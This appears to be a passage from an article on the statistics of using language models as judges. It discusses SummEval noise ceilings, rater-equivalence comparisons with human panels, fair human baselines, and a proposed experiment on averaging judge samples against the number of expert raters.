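| Quality | One expert (Gh = 5) | Two experts (Gh = 9) | Three experts (Gh = 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.748 | 0.847 | 0.890 |
| Consistency | 0.949 | 0.973 | 0.982 |
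| Fluency | 0.853 | 0.918 | 0.943 |
| Relevance | 0.673 | 0.790 | 0.845 |

If a researcher replaced one expert's coherence ratings with the average of all three experts' ratings, any judge's correlation with the human scores should rise by about 19%. The main cause would be the smaller error in the average, not the increase from 5 to 13 possible human scores. The true limits may be somewhat lower than these, because the experts had seen each other's scores before revising their own.

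Human error is not the main obstacle for the judges in Narayanan's study. The largest, Qwen2.5 32B, reached 64% of the limit for coherence and 46% for fluency. It and five smaller Qwen2.5 models gave expected scores calculated directly from their probabilities. These scores had no sampling noise and could take almost any value between 1 and 5, so they were far finer than the experts' scores. Yet the average correlation with the experts ranged from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the largest, a difference that must come from how well the models judged the summaries.

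### How many people a judge is worth

Finer scores are also not necessarily more reliable when researchers compare a judge with groups of people. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 36 people rate how well ten types of advertisement would fit at 31 points in chatbot responses. Each person rated all 310 combinations from 1 to 5, and several LLM judges did the same.

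Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with the average ratings of 36 people. GPT-5 could give five different scores, while the average of 36 people's ratings can take 145 values. The researchers also compared each participant's ratings with the average of the other 35, and GPT-5 agreed with the group better than 29 of the 36 participants did.

They also measured rater equivalence, the number of people whose average rating would match the group as well as the judge does. They drew random committees of different sizes and correlated each committee's average with the average of everyone else. GPT-5's rater equivalence was about two. A committee of two has nine possible averages, so GPT-5 matched the group about as well with just over half as many possible scores.

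Larger committees agreed much better with the group, but averaging several LLM judges brought only modest gains. Xu and colleagues suggest that different LLMs are less independent of each other than people are. Repeated samples from one model are probably even less independent, since they share all of that model's biases.

The reliability formula gives a rough estimate of the difference. If two people together reach 0.66, five would reach about 0.81 and ten about 0.89. A judge that starts at 0.66 with a reliability of 0.9 could reach only about 0.70, however many samples a researcher averaged.

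### Comparing judges and people on equal terms

Researchers often claim that a judge agrees with people better than people agree with each other. The claim can be misleading if they compare the judge with an average of many raters but each person with only one other person. The average contains less random error, so it is easier to match.

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.715 between a judge and the mean of 16 experts, and an average of 0.158 between pairs of experts. By the reliability formula, one expert would correlate at about 0.34 with the mean of the other 15. The judge still does much better, but about a third of its apparent lead comes from comparing the judge with a mean and the experts with each other.

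On SummEval, comparing the judge and a human expert with averages of the same number of experts can change the result. For relevance, Narayanan found that Qwen2.5 32B had a correlation of 0.594 with the average of all three experts, and that one expert had a correlation of 0.595 with the average of the other two. These are nearly equal, but the judge's expected correlation with an average of only two experts is about 0.56, slightly below the expert's.

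He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, applied this kind of correction to three software-engineering datasets. They held out each human rater in turn and measured that person's agreement with the median of the others. The table compares this baseline with the usual one for five of the nine sets of ratings, using Krippendorff's alpha. The judges are the best from the original studies.

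| Ratings | Individual people with each other | Judge with human median | One person with median of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages, reason for the change | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Commit messages, description of the change | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Java summaries, content | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Python summaries, content | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

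By the usual baseline, the judges beat people on readability and on the reason for a change. With the held-out rater as the baseline, people beat the judges in all five rows, though the readability difference could be due to chance.

Examining only texts that people disagree about also makes any outside rater look good, because it lowers the measured agreement among the raters who disagreed. On the most disputed code summaries, GPT-4 Turbo appeared to beat people by 0.43 on content in both Java and Python. But when He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place and selected summaries by the other raters' disagreement, the human had a similar lead, 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. The same could happen on SummEval if a researcher used only summaries with fractional averages, because the experts disagreed on those.

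*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids unequal averaging by replacing one person's rating with the judge's and checking whether agreement within the panel falls. The panel keeps the same size and scale, so its average has the same number of possible values before and after the swap. When judges reasoned before answering, they passed the test in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations. On SummEval, agreement was 0.60 among people, 0.65 with Gemini 3.1 Pro in one person's place, and 0.54 with GPT-5.6 Terra in that place.

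A judge can therefore agree with the experts more closely than another expert does, at least on some tasks. Human disagreement limits the correlation researchers can measure, but it doesn't prevent a judge from assessing quality more reliably than a single person. He et al. found no consistent improvement from newer models on their software-engineering data, so the result on SummEval may not carry over to other tasks.

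### An experiment that moves the threshold

As suggested earlier, a researcher could move the threshold by using the ratings of one, two or three SummEval experts. Some public copies of the data contain each expert's separate ratings, so the experiment could run like this:

1. Have a judge score every summary ten times on a 1–5 scale at a temperature of 1.
2. For each N from 1 to 10, average N of the ten samples. Repeat this with different random selections of samples.
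3. Make human scores from one, two and all three experts. There are three ways to choose one expert and three ways to choose two, so average the results over these choices.
4. Calculate Pearson's *r* for every combination of N and number of experts.

The next table shows the expected results for coherence if noise explains the whole gain. The assumptions are that a single judge score has a reliability of 0.6 and that the judge's correlation with the three-expert average would be 0.60 with unlimited samples.

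| Human scores | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert (Gh = 5) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Two experts (Gh = 9) | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Three experts (Gh = 13) | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Before rounding, every row rises by 17% from one sample to three and by 25% from one to ten. If matching Gh also matters, going from one sample to three should raise agreement by a larger percentage with three experts than with one, because a judge compared with one expert already matches Gh with one sample. If scores finer than the human ones hurt agreement, the one-expert curve should be the first to level off or fall.

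A bend in a single curve would prove little, because all three thresholds fall within the first three samples, where noise reduction makes the curve bend anyway. The researcher has to compare the shapes of the three curves and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole articles, since summaries of the same article are not independent.

Changing the number of experts changes both Gh and the reliability of the human scores. A fourth set of human scores, the average of all three experts rounded to the nearest whole number, would help to separate the two effects. It has only five possible values, like one expert's ratings, but keeps most of the reliability of the three-expert average. If Gh matters, its curve should have the same shape as the one-expert curve. If only reliability matters, its curve should have the same shape as the others and lie slightly below the three-expert curve.

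Kendall's *τ* is a poor choice for the main result because using fewer experts produces more ties, which changes the highest value a judge can reach. The version of the data also matters. Narayanan warns that one widely used copy contains only the averaged scores and that another includes a seventeenth system. The copy released with PairS, a method for ranking texts by comparing them in pairs, has all the individual ratings for the original 16 systems.

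A larger panel would test this more clearly. Xu and colleagues' data include 36 raters, so a researcher could place the threshold anywhere from 1 to 36 samples. With 20 of those raters, for example, a judge on the same 1–5 scale would reach Gh at 20 samples. At a reliability of 0.6, noise reduction should raise the correlation by only about 0.5% between 15 and 20 samples, so a large rise that stopped at 20 would be hard to explain without a threshold.
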